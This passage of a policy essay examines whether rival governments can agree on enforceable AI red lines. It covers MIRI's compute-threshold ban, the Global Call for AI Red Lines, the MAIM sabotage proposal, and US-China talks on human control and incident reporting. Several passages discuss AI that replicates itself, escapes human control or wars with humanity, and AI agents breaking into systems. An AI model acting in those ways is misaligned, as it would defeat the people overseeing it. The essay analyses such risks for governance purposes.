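Rivals who agree to a complete ban don't have to choose a number, but they still have to define what they are banning. MIRI's draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model fits that definition, so the draft treats anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Although the ban sounds like a difference in kind, inspectors would enforce it using a limit of degree, 10^24 FLOP.

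The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI uses and behaviours, with strong means of enforcement. Its organisers' examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, deploying it to impersonate people without telling them, and building systems that replicate or improve themselves without permission.

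A critic objected that almost none of these examples contains a clear line. People already use AI for surveillance and impersonation, and models improve steadily at tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop them. For comparison, he offered some red lines of his own, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, and said he could not see what made the official examples any clearer.

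One of the organisers accepted that some of the lines had grey areas, but replied that the appeal was only a first step and that a technical body could work out the details. He also argued that an arbitrary line can still be useful. In his example, regulators might require that a nuclear plant have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. They could have added or removed a zero, but having some threshold mattered more than the exact number.

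A nuclear regulator can impose an arbitrary figure on the plants it licenses, and lawmakers have set compute thresholds in the same way. Rival governments would have to negotiate a figure and then find a way to check it. The organiser also cited OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber ability as a line that was ready to use, but OpenAI later decided that Astra had crossed that line and then released it.

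The critic's objection is weakest against the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. That ban is close to all-or-none, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of such decisions. They extended the idea in November 2026, when, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

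Schelling would have expected rivals to find a rule like this before they found a cap on compute. The rule still leaves some matters of degree. The two sides may disagree about which operations are major, and an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is only weakly involved. Neither government can see from outside whether the other is complying. The two governments also give up little by agreeing, since each has its own reasons to keep control of its armed forces. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

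### One state acting alone

In the example, a government willing to enforce the limit alone could choose to impose sanctions only when its own estimate of a run's size exceeded 3 × 10^26. It would then never punish a country that had complied, and it would catch a run of twice the permitted size about a third of the time. The line it enforced would not rise.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose an arrangement of this sort, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any AI project that could upset the balance of power. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks, or even physical attacks on data centres.

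MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that MAIM has no clear red line that a rival could monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems improve AI without people. He expects this to take months, which would leave time for sabotage, but MIRI replies that it might be much faster. AI also speeds up human researchers a little more with each new model, so a government could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

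MIRI also finds part of the proposal circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage would give a government leverage to demand inspections. But that threat is convincing only if the government can already tell when a project crosses a line, and it may need the inspections to do so.

Sabotage might not stop a determined rival either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved version. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and the projects slowed but continued. The prospect of delay may not deter a government that believes superintelligence would let its rival dominate the world.

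The objection about red lines is convincing, especially since OpenAI itself needed weeks to decide whether Astra had crossed one. MIRI's alternative is to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them. Those are also matters of degree, but a rival has a better chance of counting chips than of judging how much of a company's research is automated. However, MIRI is defending its own approach, and an early line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

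Export controls are a milder way for one state to act alone. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again on 16 November 2026, including restrictions on renting computing power abroad. But Bessent said that China was buying few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will have less power to enforce a limit alone.

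### Whether a rival can answer in kind

Limits in arms races have often held because each side could match the other's violations. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Schelling's work to argue that a war between people and AI systems could lack this symmetry. Armies spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians of its own to protect. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. Goldstein suggests creating symmetries, for example by giving AI systems a territory or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

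His argument is about humans and machines, and the United States and China are much more alike. Both have data centres and companies that train large models, so each could answer a forbidden training run with one of its own, but it might not want to. During the Cold War, the United States could respond to a larger Soviet nuclear test with a larger test of its own without putting itself in much more danger. But if a government supports an AI limit because it thinks a model above the limit might escape human control, training one in reply would double the risk it was trying to avoid. Its rival may therefore doubt that it would respond. A government that sees the limit mainly as a way to keep its rival from getting ahead can make a more believable threat, so the limit might be easier to enforce between governments that were less afraid of AI.

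The rivals could penalize a violation by cutting off chips or trade instead of by starting another training run. This would be safer, but each side would have to know in advance what response the other considered fair.

### What Washington and Beijing have begun to share

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI training. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue covers how each country tests advanced models and how the two governments would tell each other about serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

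Even a channel for reporting incidents needs a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in is easier to recognise than "serious" harm, which is a matter of degree, but a rule covering every break-in might produce too many reports to read.

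The channel could still be useful practice for a stricter limit. When one government sends a report, both know that the other has the same information. The two governments in the example lacked this shared knowledge. But the sender decides what to report, and a government is least likely to volunteer the incident its rival most wants to know about.

The two governments so far describe their agreements differently. Bessent spoke of human involvement in major military operations, but China's official news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their dispute over advanced chips remains unresolved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes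 linger*).
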